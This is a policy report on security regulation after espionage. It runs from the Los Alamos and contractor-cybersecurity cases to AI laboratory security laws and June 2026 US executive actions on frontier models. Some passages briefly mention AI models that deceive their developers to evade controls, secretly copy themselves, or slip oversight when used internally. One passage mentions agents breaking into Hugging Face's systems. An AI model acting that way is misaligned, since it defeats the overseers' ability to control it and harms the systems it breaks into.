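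### The Los Alamos scandal of 1999

In 1995 an informant gave the CIA a Chinese document that described features of the W-88, a compact American warhead carried on submarine missiles. The Energy Department, which owns the nuclear weapons laboratories, and the FBI secretly investigated the leak for more than three years. In February 1998 President Clinton ordered the department to strengthen its defences against spies, but it was slow to comply.

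The New York Times published the story on 6 March 1999. Two days later Los Alamos, the New Mexico laboratory that had designed the W-88, fired Wen Ho Lee, a Taiwan-born American scientist who worked on software for simulating warheads. In May a House committee chaired by Christopher Cox, a California Republican, released the public version of its report on China. The committee's Republicans and Democrats had approved the report unanimously. They concluded that China had stolen design information on the most advanced American thermonuclear weapons.

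In June, a presidential advisory panel led by Warren Rudman, a former Republican senator, proposed placing the laboratories under an agency largely or wholly independent of the Energy Department. The panel pointed to about a hundred earlier reports on the department's failings and judged it incapable of reforming itself.

Congress chose the milder version and put it in the annual defence bill, which Clinton signed on 5 October. The law created the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), a partly autonomous agency inside the Energy Department with its own security and counterintelligence chiefs. It also required lie detector tests for people in sensitive programmes. The companies and universities that run the laboratories under contract now faced fines of up to $100,000 for each violation of the rules on classified information.

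The Energy Department finished its procedures for imposing the fines in January 2005, more than five years after the law passed. In 2007 it proposed a $3 million fine against the University of California, which had run Los Alamos, after police responding to a drug call found classified documents in a former worker's home.

### What later reviews made of the case

Prosecutors charged Lee in December 1999 with 59 counts of mishandling weapons files, which he had copied to an unsecured computer and portable tapes. They never charged him with giving anything to China. He spent nine months in jail, mostly in solitary confinement, before pleading guilty to one count. The government dropped the rest, and the judge apologised to him in court. A Justice Department review found that investigators had settled on Lee and Los Alamos without good reason to rule out other sources. Many other offices and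 contractors also had information on the W-88.

The size of the loss is also uncertain. In April 1999 American intelligence agencies agreed that espionage had probably sped up China's weapons programme, but they could not separate its effect from that of China's own research, published work and contacts between scientists.

In 2002, a National Academies committee described a basic statistical problem with the lie detector tests. It estimated that in a workforce of 10,000 that included ten spies, a test sensitive enough to catch eight of them would also flag almost 1,600 innocent people, or about 200 for every spy caught.

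The new agency disappointed many of its supporters. In 2000 two hard drives containing weapons data went missing at Los Alamos and were later found behind a photocopier. In 2012 an 82-year-old nun and two other peace activists cut through the fences at a Tennessee plant and reached the building that stores its bomb-grade uranium. Two years later an advisory panel created by Congress concluded that the reorganisation had not produced the effective agency lawmakers wanted. The panel recommended folding the NNSA back into the department, but Congress did not do so, and the agency still exists.

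Congress had acted quickly, but mainly by changing who reported to whom. Reorganisation was easier than finding out how the secrets had leaked, and it needed no new power over private property because the government already owned the laboratories.

### The F-35 and the contract clauses

In April 2009 The Wall Street Journal reported that hackers had copied several terabytes of data on the F-35's design and electronics. Former officials told the newspaper that the attacks appeared to come from China. Lockheed Martin, the lead contractor, said it knew of no breach of classified information. Even if that was true, a large amount of unclassified design data can help a rival build an aircraft or learn how to detect one.

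The Defense Department could respond without Congress by changing its own contracts. It published an early proposal in March 2010 and a final rule in November 2013, which added a clause, DFARS 252.204-7012, to the department's purchasing regulations. The clause required contractors that held sensitive technical data to apply a set of security controls and report cyber incidents within 72 hours.

In August 2015 the department extended the clause to more kinds of information and switched to a standard written for private companies. The new version took effect immediately, before companies could comment, and many protested that they could not comply so quickly. By December the department had given them until the end of 2017.

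The standard has 110 requirements, including a second proof of identity at login and limits on who can access sensitive files. According to GAO's *Defense Contractor Cybersecurity* (2026), the defence industry has about 200,000 companies.

### How self-certification failed

Contractors accepted the security clause when they signed a contract, but the Defense Department did not routinely check whether they complied. In early 2018, weeks after the compliance deadline, Chinese hackers stole 614 gigabytes of data on submarine warfare, including plans for a new missile, from a Navy contractor. The Washington Post reported the theft that June. In July 2019 the department's inspector general found that contractors did not consistently apply the required protections, according to GAO.

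From late 2020 many defence contractors had to score their own cybersecurity and send the result to the US Department of Defense. A perfect score was 110, and a company that met none of the requirements would score −203. MORSECORP, a Massachusetts contractor, reported 104. In 2022 an outside consultant told it that the true figure was −142, but the company corrected its score only after receiving a government subpoena. In March 2025 it agreed to pay $4.6 million to settle a whistleblower's lawsuit.

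Prosecutors brought that case under the False Claims Act, which penalises companies that knowingly bill the government for something they did not deliver. The Act has become the main way to punish false self-assessments. In November 2026 two aerospace companies, ILC Dover and ILC Astrospace, settled similar allegations for $13 million. Legal 500's *DOJ Reaches $13 Million False Claims Act Settlement With Defense Contractors* (2026) describes missing security plans, inaccurate assessments and an unapproved cloud service. The government did not identify any theft of data.

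Such penalties give executives a good reason to be careful about what they sign, but they come late. The government alleged that the ILC companies had submitted false claims from January 2018 to October 2024, and a spy would need far less time than that.

### From outside checks back to self-assessment

The department's answer to weak self-certification was the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification, or CMMC. It created the programme in 2020 and simplified it in 2024, after complaints that the first version was too complex. The current version has three levels:

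- Level 1 covers basic contract information. Companies assess themselves against 15 requirements.
- Level 2 covers more sensitive information and uses the 110 requirements. Some companies assess themselves, while others need a certificate from an accredited private assessor.
- Level 3 adds 24 requirements aimed at the most capable hackers, and government staff carry out the assessment.

CMMC began to appear in contracts on 10 November 2025, more than 16 years after the F-35 report. A company without the required status could not win the contract, according to Cooley's *DoD Releases Long-Awaited Final Rule Implementing Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification Contract Clause* (2025). For the first year, companies would mostly assess themselves. Outside assessments would generally be required from November 2026 (Squire Patton Boggs, *The CMMC DFARS Final Rule Goes Live*, 2025).

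ExecutiveBiz's *Summit 7 Reaches Milestone* (2026) reported in May, six months before the deadline, that about 120,000 organisations would need Level 2 certification and that less than 1% had it. The figures come from a company that sells compliance services, and a business without a certificate may still have good security.

On 13 July 2026 the Defense Department, which now also calls itself the War Department, suspended the outside assessments. It said there were too few assessors to meet the deadline and that the costs were driving small businesses out of defence work (War Department, 2026). GAO had warned in March that the department had no documented plan for a shortage of assessors.

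The complaint about cost has some merit. At a House hearing in November, the head of a five-person company said he had been quoted just under $200,000 to prepare for an assessment, pay the assessor and make any necessary fixes. MeriTalk's *Small Defense Contractors Urge Pentagon to Fix CMMC Data Marking* reports that witnesses also blamed the government for labelling too much information as sensitive. Better labelling would reduce the number of companies that need expensive protection, without weakening the standard.

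The Small Business Administration, a federal agency that represents small companies, estimated the cost at up to $593,800 for a small company that needs an outside assessment and $388,600 for one that can assess itself, according to Troutman (2026). If those figures are comparable, dropping the outside assessment saves about a third of the cost. Most of the expense comes from meeting and documenting the requirements, which companies still have to do, so the suspension saves the most money for companies that do not actually meet them.

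The Cyber AB, which accredits CMMC assessors, told the department that there was "absolutely no substitute for third-party verification". It has an interest in saying so, but the MORSECORP case supports its argument.

SC Media's *Pentagon weighs CMMC reforms after industry feedback* (2026) reports that the department received more than 1,100 responses and that over half supported the pause. Most of the people who answer such a request would have to pay for the rule, so this was not a neutral poll. In September the department told contracting officers to remove the outside assessments from contracts. Its review had outlined some short- and medium-term changes by late October, according to Federal News Network's *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC* (2026), but the pause was still in effect at the time of the November hearing.

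The underlying contract clause and self-assessment requirement remain in force. Some large contractors still want certificates from their suppliers. In a summer survey by Redspin, an assessment company, only 10.6% of subcontractors said their main contractors had paused the certificate requirement, according to MeriTalk's *DIB Organizations Continue CMMC Efforts Despite Phase 2 Pause* (2026).

### The limits of buying security

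A government that imposes security through contracts has to be willing to reject a supplier that does not meet its requirements. The Defense Department wanted secure contractors, but it also wanted more weapons, sooner and from more companies. When these aims conflicted, it dropped the outside checks. Michael Duffey, its head of acquisition, said industry could not build quickly if it was "drowning in peacetime paperwork".

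Mitch and colleagues found a similar problem with FedRAMP, the federal programme that approves cloud services. It could not process applications fast enough, so some agencies used services it had not approved.

They expect purchasing conditions to produce only moderate security at AI laboratories, because the government might have to keep its terms lenient to attract developers. An agency that depended on one laboratory's models might also find it very hard to stop buying them, and the laboratory would know that.

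### Salt Typhoon

In autumn 2024 the press reported that hackers working for the Chinese state, whom investigators called Salt Typhoon, had spent months inside the networks of American telephone companies. The hackers collected records of who had called whom, listened to some calls, and reached the systems that the companies use to carry out court-ordered wiretaps. Their targets included the phones of Donald Trump and his running mate, JD Vance.

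By the end of December the White House had counted nine affected companies. Neuberger, then the deputy national security adviser, said that at one of them a single administrator account had access to more than 100,000 routers. Companies can fix such a basic weakness without secret intelligence.

Customers could still make calls, and most could not tell whether anyone had taken their records. The government's Cyber Safety Review Board had begun an investigation that might have explained publicly what went wrong. In January 2025 the new administration dismissed the board's members before they could finish.

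### The FCC's ruling and its withdrawal

The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates telephone companies, issued its response on 16 January 2025, four days before the change of president. It relied on the Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act, a 1994 law that requires companies to be able to carry out wiretaps. Under Section 105, they must ensure that interceptions on their premises happen only with legal authority and an employee's involvement.

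The FCC's Democratic majority concluded that a company could not do this if hackers could get into its network. It therefore ruled that the 1994 law already required telephone companies to secure their networks against unlawful access and interception. According to TLP's *FCC Releases Adopted Order on Reconsideration Rescinding the CALEA Declaratory Ruling* (2025), the ruling also suggested that a company could break the law by neglecting certain security practices. The FCC separately proposed detailed rules, including one that would require each company to certify annually that it had a plan for managing cyber risks.

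Three trade associations representing telephone, wireless and cable companies petitioned the FCC on 18 February to reconsider the ruling. By November Republicans held the majority on the commission, and on the 20th they voted 2–1 to withdraw the ruling and the proposed rules.

The majority's main argument was that the 1994 law did not create a general duty to secure a network. It said the proposed rules rested partly on a misreading of the law and would not have worked anyway. Chairman Brendan Carr described the ruling as rushed out in the last days of the Biden administration, according to Bloomberg Law's *FCC Rescinds Biden-Era Cyber Rule Meant to Address Salt Typhoon* (2025). The FCC (2025) added that companies had strengthened their defences after months of talks with the agency. In USTelecom's *Joint Statement on FCC Rescinding Declaratory Ruling on CALEA* (2025), the associations welcomed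 the vote and said companies needed the freedom to respond quickly to new threats.

Gomez (2025), the lone dissenter, argued in *Statement of Commissioner Anna M. Gomez* that Salt Typhoon had shown that companies had little incentive to fix the weaknesses that let the hackers in.

The legal objection was serious, because Congress wrote the 1994 law mainly to help the police tap phones, and since 2024 courts have not had to defer to an agency's reading of an unclear statute. A judge might well have struck the ruling down. But that was a reason to ask Congress for clearer powers or write a narrower rule, not evidence that voluntary measures are enough. The companies' improvements may be real, but the public cannot check them, and no company faces a penalty under the withdrawn ruling if it stops making them.

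TSA's pipeline directives would be harder to undo on such grounds, because its statute expressly allows them.

### Britain's telecoms security law

Britain's Parliament passed the Telecommunications (Security) Act in November 2021, three years before Salt Typhoon became public and without a comparable incident. A government review in 2019 had found that telephone companies had too little commercial reason to invest in security, much the same point that Gomez later made.

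The act requires companies to identify and reduce the risk of security breaches and to prepare for those that still occur. Detailed regulations took effect in October 2022, and a code of practice gives larger companies earlier deadlines than smaller ones. Ofcom, the communications regulator, can demand information, inspect premises and fine a company up to 10% of its turnover. Ministers can also restrict the use of equipment from suppliers they consider a threat to national security.

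That last power helps explain why the law passed. For several years Britain had argued over whether to let Huawei, a Chinese manufacturer, supply its 5G networks, and the United States pressed it to refuse. The dispute made telecoms security a prominent political issue even though nobody had shown that a major theft had occurred. Companies objected to the cost of removing equipment. BT estimated that an early limit on Huawei would cost it £500 million. The government had a large majority and went ahead despite the objections.

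It is not yet clear whether the act can keep Salt Typhoon out. In August 2025 British officials said they had seen some related activity in the country. Some deadlines in the code run until 2028, so it is too early to judge the full set of protections. But the duties come from a statute written for the purpose, and Ofcom cannot cancel them with a vote.

### Invisible harm or opposition from those who pay

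Invisible harm does not appear to be the main obstacle to regulation. Congress passed a law on the weapons laboratories within seven months of the Times story, even though nobody could establish what China had taken. Britain passed its act without any visible damage.

Secrecy seems to delay regulation after espionage more than the lack of visible damage does. American officials had known about the suspected warhead theft since 1995, but Congress created the new agency only after a newspaper published the story and the public learned a suspect's name. The Republican Congress also had good reason to pursue a scandal that embarrassed a Democratic president. Publicity had a similar effect after the Metcalf shooting.

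Divided authority explains little of the delay. The Defense Department controlled its own contracts and still took the longest of the three. The FCC moved quickly even though its legal power was doubtful, and opponents later used that doubt to justify the withdrawal.

Opposition from the companies that would pay explains the outcomes better. The 1999 law put most of the work on a government department, while the defence rules imposed large costs on many small companies and the FCC's ruling threatened an industry represented by three national associations. But opposition alone was not enough. The associations won only after an election had changed the FCC's majority, and BT's objections did not stop a determined British government.

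A rule may still be easier to remove when the harm it addresses is invisible. A small manufacturer can show Congress a $200,000 quote for compliance, but nobody can identify the thefts that a security measure prevented. When the FCC withdrew its ruling, customers saw no immediate change in how their phones worked.

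## Security rules for AI laboratories adopted before the summer of 2026

AI laboratories had several security lapses in 2022 and 2023 that later became public, but none led to a rule. Lawmakers in the European Union and three American states adopted the laws that now cover laboratories' security because they expected trouble and wanted to act before it happened. Security was only one of the lawmakers' concerns, and they left companies a lot of freedom to decide how much security to have.

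### Three early incidents

In February 2023 Meta offered Llama, a group of language models, to researchers who applied for access. About a week later someone posted the models' weights on 4chan, an anonymous message board. Meta asked websites to remove their copies, but the weights had already spread too widely to be contained. In June Senators Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, wrote to Mark Zuckerberg to criticise the weak protection and ask how Meta had assessed the risks. Their letter led to no rule, and in July Meta published its next model, Llama 2, for almost anyone to download.

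Early in 2023 a hacker got into an internal forum where OpenAI's employees discussed their work, and took details about the design of its technology. The hacker did not reach the systems that held the models. OpenAI told its staff and board in April but did not tell the public or the FBI. It believed that the hacker was a private individual with no ties to a foreign government, and that no customer data had been taken. The New York Times revealed the breach in July 2024. Later that month five senators wrote to OpenAI about its safety promises and its treatment of employees. Among many other questions, they asked how it would stop foreign adversaries from stealing a model.

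In the third case, Linwei Ding, a software engineer at Google, began copying confidential files in May 2022 while building ties with Chinese technology companies. The files described the chips and software in Google's AI data centres, not model weights. Prosecutors charged him in March 2024, and a jury convicted him of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets in January 2026. The 1996 law that prosecutors used punishes theft but sets no rules for how companies protect their secrets.

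The circumstances of each incident help explain why officials did so little. Meta soon gave away a better model than the one that had leaked. OpenAI did not publicly disclose its breach for more than a year. Ding's conviction showed that prosecutors already had the law they needed, whereas the Harris case had exposed a gap in the law.

As of December 2026, no laboratory or government appears to have publicly confirmed the theft of a leading closed model's weights. The closest confirmed cases are leaks by people with legitimate access, including those of Llama and of an older model from the French company Mistral, which an employee of a Mistral customer posted online in January 2024. This is weak evidence that no theft has happened, because a company may not notice one and, in the United States, often does not have to report it.

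### Two federal rules that did not last

President Biden's executive order of 30 October 2023 used the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law, to demand information from AI companies. Convergence Analysis (2024) lists what they had to report to the Commerce Department, including their physical and cyber protections for model weights and the training process. The duty applied to models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. The reporting duty did not require any particular level of protection, so a company with poor security could comply by describing it accurately.

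Commerce proposed a detailed reporting regulation in September 2024 but never finished it. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office.

Convergence Analysis had doubted that such rules would change much, arguing that the laboratories already had strong reasons to protect their property and that agencies probably lacked the skill to judge their defences. The first argument looks weaker now that Anthropic has reported, in August 2026, that its protections were not designed to stop the most capable states. The second has held up better, because DHS needed years to learn how to review the security plans of chemical plants.

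The other attempt was an export rule that Commerce issued in January 2025, in the last week of the Biden administration. It required a licence to send the weights of the most powerful models to most countries, but exempted weights that anyone could download. Companies from the United States and its close allies could move weights more freely if they stored them under specified security conditions. The rule did not govern how companies protected weights inside the United States, where the leading laboratories keep much of their computing.

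On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply with most of the rule, the Commerce Department announced that it would rescind the rule and not enforce it. Officials called it too complex and bureaucratic. Neither measure needed a vote in Congress to take effect or to be dropped by the new administration.

### Four laws compared

The surviving laws are statutes, so they remain in force when a new president or governor takes office. The table compares their security provisions as enacted.

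| | EU AI Act and its Code of Practice | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | Duties from August 2025, enforcement from August 2026 | January 2026 | January 2027 | Registration in January 2027, security plan and audits in January 2028 |
| Who is covered | Providers of the most capable models on the EU market, presumed to be those above 10^25 operations | Developers of models above 10^26 operations; most duties only for those with revenue over $500 million | Same as California, for models developed, deployed or operating in the state | Same as California |
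| What needs protection | The model and its physical infrastructure | Unreleased model weights | Same as California | Same as California |
| Against whom | Under the Code, at least non-state outsiders and insiders | "Internal or external parties" | Same as California | Same as California |
| Incident reports | Without undue delay; under the Code, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
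| Who checks | The European Commission's AI Office | Office of Emergency Services reviews incident reports; attorney general enforces | New office in the Department of Financial Services; attorney general enforces | Private auditor every year; state emergency agency and attorney general |
| Maximum fine | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |

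These laws cover few companies. In a statement on artificialintelligenceact.eu, the experts who led the drafting of the European code's safety chapter said they had assumed it would apply to about 5 to 15 providers. They also warned that the computing threshold could soon cover models that were no longer among the most capable. The American threshold is ten times higher. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* reports that only a handful of models exceed it now, but analysts expect about 30 to exceed it by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030.

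### Europe's "adequate" cybersecurity

The EU AI Act requires providers of the most capable models to ensure "an adequate level of cybersecurity protection". The act does not define "adequate", so companies look to the Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes the code as a voluntary tool for complying with the act, and *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains that companies can also comply in other ways. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the whole code, xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta refused to sign.

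A company that signs the code must set a "Security Goal", which names the attackers its defences should stop. ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) notes that the appropriate measures depend on this goal. The code's listed measures include recording every device and location that holds weights, encrypting the weights in storage, screening staff, and having outsiders test the defences. A company may substitute other measures that achieve the same objectives. According to ASIS International, the protection must last for the model's whole life and prevent unauthorised release, access or theft.

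A March 2025 draft of the code set RAND's SL3 as the minimum security goal. The final code dropped the reference, but its wording is still close to SL3 because every goal must cover non-state outsiders and insiders. Without the reference, inspectors no longer have a published standard to use. Anthropic's ASL-3 standard, for example, excludes sophisticated insiders. The code does not say how sophisticated an insider a company must be able to stop, so the Commission would have to decide whether that exclusion is acceptable.

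The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) also says that appropriate measures will often mean adopting "at least the state of the art". This wording could raise the requirement over time without a new law, because if one laboratory builds much better defences, the Commission can ask why the others have not. But the state of the art may stay near SL3 if all the leading laboratories do.

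The Commission can demand information, examine models, order a recall and impose fines. These powers took effect on 2 August 2026, and the Commission sent information requests that month, after the summer's agent break-ins.

### One clause in three states

California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025. The law, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), requires large developers to write, publish and follow a "frontier AI framework", a document that explains how they manage catastrophic risks. Its ten topics include how the company keeps insiders and outsiders from altering or transferring unreleased model weights without permission. They also include the risk that a model used inside the company will get around oversight, so the framework should also deal with some containment failures.

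New York and Illinois copied the clause on weights word for word. The New York State Assembly's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) requires somewhat more explanation, because developers must describe "in detail" how they handle each topic. New York's new office can also write rules, including additional reporting requirements, while California's law gives its emergency office much narrower powers. Large developers will have to register with New York and pay for the office's work. Registration resembles a licence because a company may not operate without it, but the office cannot refuse to register a company because its security is poor.

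The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* added an audit requirement. A large developer must hire an independent firm every year to check whether the developer has complied with the transparency and framework requirements. The auditor gets the unredacted documents, and neither company may have a financial stake in the other. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days.

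Auditors will have to report any material breach of a company's own security promises, but the act does not require them to judge whether those promises were good enough. The American Chemistry Council's voluntary code for chemical plants had the same weakness.

### The stronger versions

Lawmakers in California and New York had earlier passed bills that required developers to secure their models. California's *SB 1047*, from 2024, would have required reasonable protection against unauthorised access, including by sophisticated attackers, and a report within 72 hours if someone stole the weights. It also provided for audits and statements of compliance to the attorney general. Governor Newsom vetoed it in September 2024 and asked a group of experts for advice.

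The group's final report, in June 2025, recommended a "trust, but verify" approach, and SB 53 drew on it, according to the California State Senate. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee (2025) called the bill "light-touch" and noted that it "does not prescribe any particular standards" for the companies' plans. The version the committee reviewed would still have required audits from 2030, but the enacted law does not require them.

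New York's legislature passed its first version of the RAISE Act in June 2025. This version required reasonable cybersecurity protections (Americans for Responsible Innovation, *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard*, 2025) and allowed fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones (Willkie, 2025). Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December after negotiating changes, and she signed those changes on 27 March 2026 (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*). The final text replaced the cybersecurity requirement with California's disclosure clause and cut the maximum fines by 90%. It also omitted the third-party audit that earlier drafts had included (MultiState, *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*).

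### When a theft has to be reported

Suppose a foreign intelligence service copies the weights of an unreleased model from a laboratory in San Francisco. The laboratory finds out the next day, and nobody has been hurt. Under California's law it has to report a "critical safety incident", which can take four forms:

1. Unauthorised access to weights, or their modification or theft, counts only if it "results in death or bodily injury". Here it has not.
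2. Harm from a catastrophic risk counts if it involves more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage or loss. Property includes intangible property, so one might argue that the stolen weights were themselves worth that much. But the harm has to come from something the model does, such as helping to make a biological weapon or carrying out a cyberattack on its own. A spy copying files does not qualify.
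3. Loss of control of a model counts only if it causes death or bodily injury.
4. Deception counts if a model uses it to get around its developer's controls, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. This could apply to a model that secretly copied itself, but not to a human thief.

So the laboratory would not have to report the theft under SB 53. New York and Illinois use the same definition, so their shorter deadlines would make no difference. If the thieves later used the model to injure someone, the laboratory would have to report the theft, but it might never learn of the connection. Other laws might still apply. For example, a company listed on an American stock exchange has to tell investors about a cyber incident within four business days of deciding that it is material.

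SB 53's whistleblower section uses a wider definition, which includes thefts of weights that cause damage to or loss of property and also covers less powerful models. But that definition only helps determine which employees the law protects, and does not require the company to report anything.

New York's original bill would have come closer to covering the theft. According to the National Law Review, the bill counted theft of weights as a safety incident if the theft gave "demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm". A laboratory could still have disputed how much the risk had increased, but it could not have declined to report the theft merely because nobody was injured.

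Whether the theft of a model's weights counts as a serious incident under the EU's AI Act depends on how binding the Commission's guidelines are. The Act defines a serious incident by its results, such as death, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or serious harm to property. The Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* explains that "property" seems to mean physical objects, so the theft might not qualify. But the Commission's guidelines count serious cybersecurity breaches, such as the copying of a model's weights, as serious incidents. The Code of Practice takes a similar approach.

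A laboratory that signed the code would therefore be expected to report the theft, even if no one was injured. One that had not signed could dispute the Commission's reading in court. It is less clear whether a laboratory would have to report an intruder who only looked at the weights, because the breach has to be "serious". The act may also not cover a model that a company uses only internally, since it applies to models on the EU market.

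The Institute for Law & AI recommends that California require reports of unauthorised access to unreleased weights, whether or not harm follows, and of autonomous cyberattacks by models. This would fix the current definition, under which a theft becomes reportable only after officials have lost the chance to prevent the harm. The institute also wants the state to be able to demand records and investigate.

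### Whether a published plan is a standard

A security standard specifies what a company must achieve, so that others can determine whether it has failed. Nuclear plants must be able to repel the attackers described in the design basis threat, and defence contractors must meet 110 requirements. The three state laws set no such standard. Two laboratories with very different defences could both comply, as long as each described its own defences accurately and followed that description.

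In *Addressing emerging AI security requirements in new laws through AI model weights*, Nee interprets the Illinois act more strictly, as requiring safeguards against theft, tampering and unauthorised access. This interpretation has some support, because the act requires a company to "implement" and "comply with" its framework, and a company with no safeguards would have little to describe in it. But the act sets no minimum, so it does not distinguish between SL2 and SL4.

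The plans still have some legal force. A company can be fined if it promises to have two people approve every request for access to its weights and then quietly stops, or if it makes a materially misleading statement about whether it follows its plan. Before these laws, such promises were voluntary, and no American authority had a specific power to penalise a laboratory for breaking them.

The company can also change its promise without permission, but after a material change to its framework it has 30 days to publish the new version and a justification. Anthropic's 2025 decision to exclude more kinds of insider from its security standard might have required such a justification had SB 53 been in force, though Anthropic called the revision minor. A company that fears fines also has a reason to promise less in the first place. Because companies may redact details to protect their cybersecurity,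 the public could have trouble spotting a weak plan.

The maximum fine under California's SB 53 is $1 million, which is less than 0.2% of the annual revenue of any company large enough to face it. Developers with annual revenue below $500 million must report incidents but face no fine under the law if they don't. A European fine could reach $600 million for a company with $20 billion in turnover, which would be enough to affect a decision about a large security programme.

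Americans for Responsible Innovation, which campaigns for stricter AI rules, argues that a federal law should let agencies turn the industry's best practices into standards and hold companies to them. If agencies did this immediately, officials might choose the wrong measures, as TSA did in its second pipeline directive. That risk is a good reason to avoid a detailed list of controls, but a weaker reason to avoid naming the attackers a laboratory should be able to stop, because the laboratory's engineers would still choose the measures.

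### Regulating in advance

The sponsors of these laws were open about acting early. Illinois state senator Mary Edly-Allen said her bill would put safeguards in place "before a preventable catastrophe occurs", according to the Illinois Senate Democrats' *Edly-Allen advances critical AI safety measure to address catastrophic risks*. Her House counterpart, Daniel Didech, told the Daily Herald that governments had also built safeguards around cars, electricity and air travel. Governor JB Pritzker signed the bill on 6 July 2026, days before OpenAI's agents got into Hugging Face's systems. He said Congress and the president should pass something similar, according to WTTW's *Pritzker Signs Landmark AI Regulation Bill That Aims to Mitigate Risks* (2026).

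*Trust but Verify* (2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington research institute, describes the dilemma legislators faced. AI changes so quickly that early rules may lock in bad policy, but waiting may leave people exposed to serious harm. The report defends SB 53 as a way to gather evidence for later laws. Companies disclose how they manage risks, officials check these disclosures, and legislators learn what a stricter law should contain.

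This is a reasonable plan for a new industry, but it depends on officials hearing about incidents. Moderate incidents are the most useful evidence because they come before a disaster, yet SB 53 does not require laboratories to report most of them. The Carnegie report says that California will need to make sure it receives enough information about serious incidents.

Acting early gave governments some institutions to work with. The EU had an AI Office with legal powers when the break-ins came to light, and California had a law to build on when it passed further AI legislation in September 2026. In Kingdon's terms, they had proposals and staff ready when the policy window opened.

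Laws passed before an incident can still be strong. Britain's telecoms security act gave Ofcom strong powers without a comparable incident to prompt it, and the EU kept a general duty to protect models, backed by large fines. The California and New York legislatures also passed stronger bills that included a duty to secure models. That duty was lost only when California's governor vetoed one bill and New York's governor renegotiated the other, at a time when neither faced pressure from a confirmed theft.

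## The US executive actions of June 2026 on frontier models

The state laws mostly require AI laboratories to follow their own plans. In June 2026 the federal government intervened far more directly, when a letter from the Commerce Department led Anthropic to withdraw two models three days after releasing them. Officials were worried about the models' capabilities and a reported flaw in one model's safeguards. Nobody had confirmed a breach or any harm, so the flaw did not qualify as even a moderate incident.

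### From Mythos to an executive order

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model with an unusual ability to find and exploit flaws in software. Such a model can help defenders repair flaws, but it can also help criminals break in. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a later version, Mythos 5, as better at finding and exploiting flaws than any other model and all but the most skilled human experts. That is the company's judgement of its own product, but federal officials took the danger seriously. Anthropic says it began working with them on a new approach about ten weeks before the end of June, which would be in the second half of April.

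On 5 May the administration announced that several developers would let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a testing body within the Commerce Department, examine models before release, according to the accounting firm EY. President Trump also planned to sign an executive order on 21 May but postponed it, saying he did not like "certain aspects". *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats* (Mitchell, 2026) mentions reports that Trump's former AI adviser David Sacks and other technology leaders had called the president.

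The order Trump signed gave the government 30 days to look at a model, down from 90 in the draft. Sean Cooksey, a former counsel to Vice President Vance, called the change "a minor win for the tech industry" in the lobbying firm BGR's analysis, *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). He thought the order was otherwise much the same as the draft, and said the industry still feared that a voluntary system would later become mandatory.

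### What Executive Order 14409 allows

Trump signed the order on 2 June. The text, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave agencies 60 days to set up the following procedure:

1. Officials develop a classified test of how well AI models can hack, and a threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models have reached it.
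2. A developer can ask whether a model it is working on is covered.
3. If it is, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to "other trusted partners".
4. The developer and the government together choose those partners, who get the model early, partly so that they can strengthen the defences of critical infrastructure.

The order counts the third step's 30 days back from a model's release to trusted partners, so the government could see the model well before the public does. News accounts often describe this step as a review in the 30 days before public release.

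The order's new procedure is voluntary for developers. Under section 3(c), nothing in the section authorises "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. That limit applies only to section 3, and section 5 preserves agencies' other legal powers. The order therefore ruled out a licence based on the new procedure, but it did not stop the Commerce Department from demanding one under export law, which the department did ten days later.

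### The letter to Anthropic

On 9 June, Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share an underlying model. Fable 5 was for general use and had strong safeguards against requests for help with hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a small group of organisations for defensive work.

Anthropic received a letter from the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, at 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June. He told the company that it needed a licence before it gave Claude Fable 5 or Claude Mythos 5 to any "foreign person", wherever that person was. Bloomberg, which had seen a copy, reported in The Straits Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* that he threatened civil and criminal penalties but did not explain why the restriction was necessary. A US official also confirmed the directive. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access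 to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* describes it as the first known of its kind.

The restriction covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone that night. Its older models stayed available.

### How an "is informed" letter works

Export law lets the Commerce Department tell an individual company, privately and in writing, that it needs a licence for a particular kind of transaction. The requirement applies at once, without public comment. The department has used these "is informed" letters fairly regularly to stop sales of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China. HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026) notes that Nvidia received one as recently as 2025. The letters often precede a broader public rule, according to Just Security's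 *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*.

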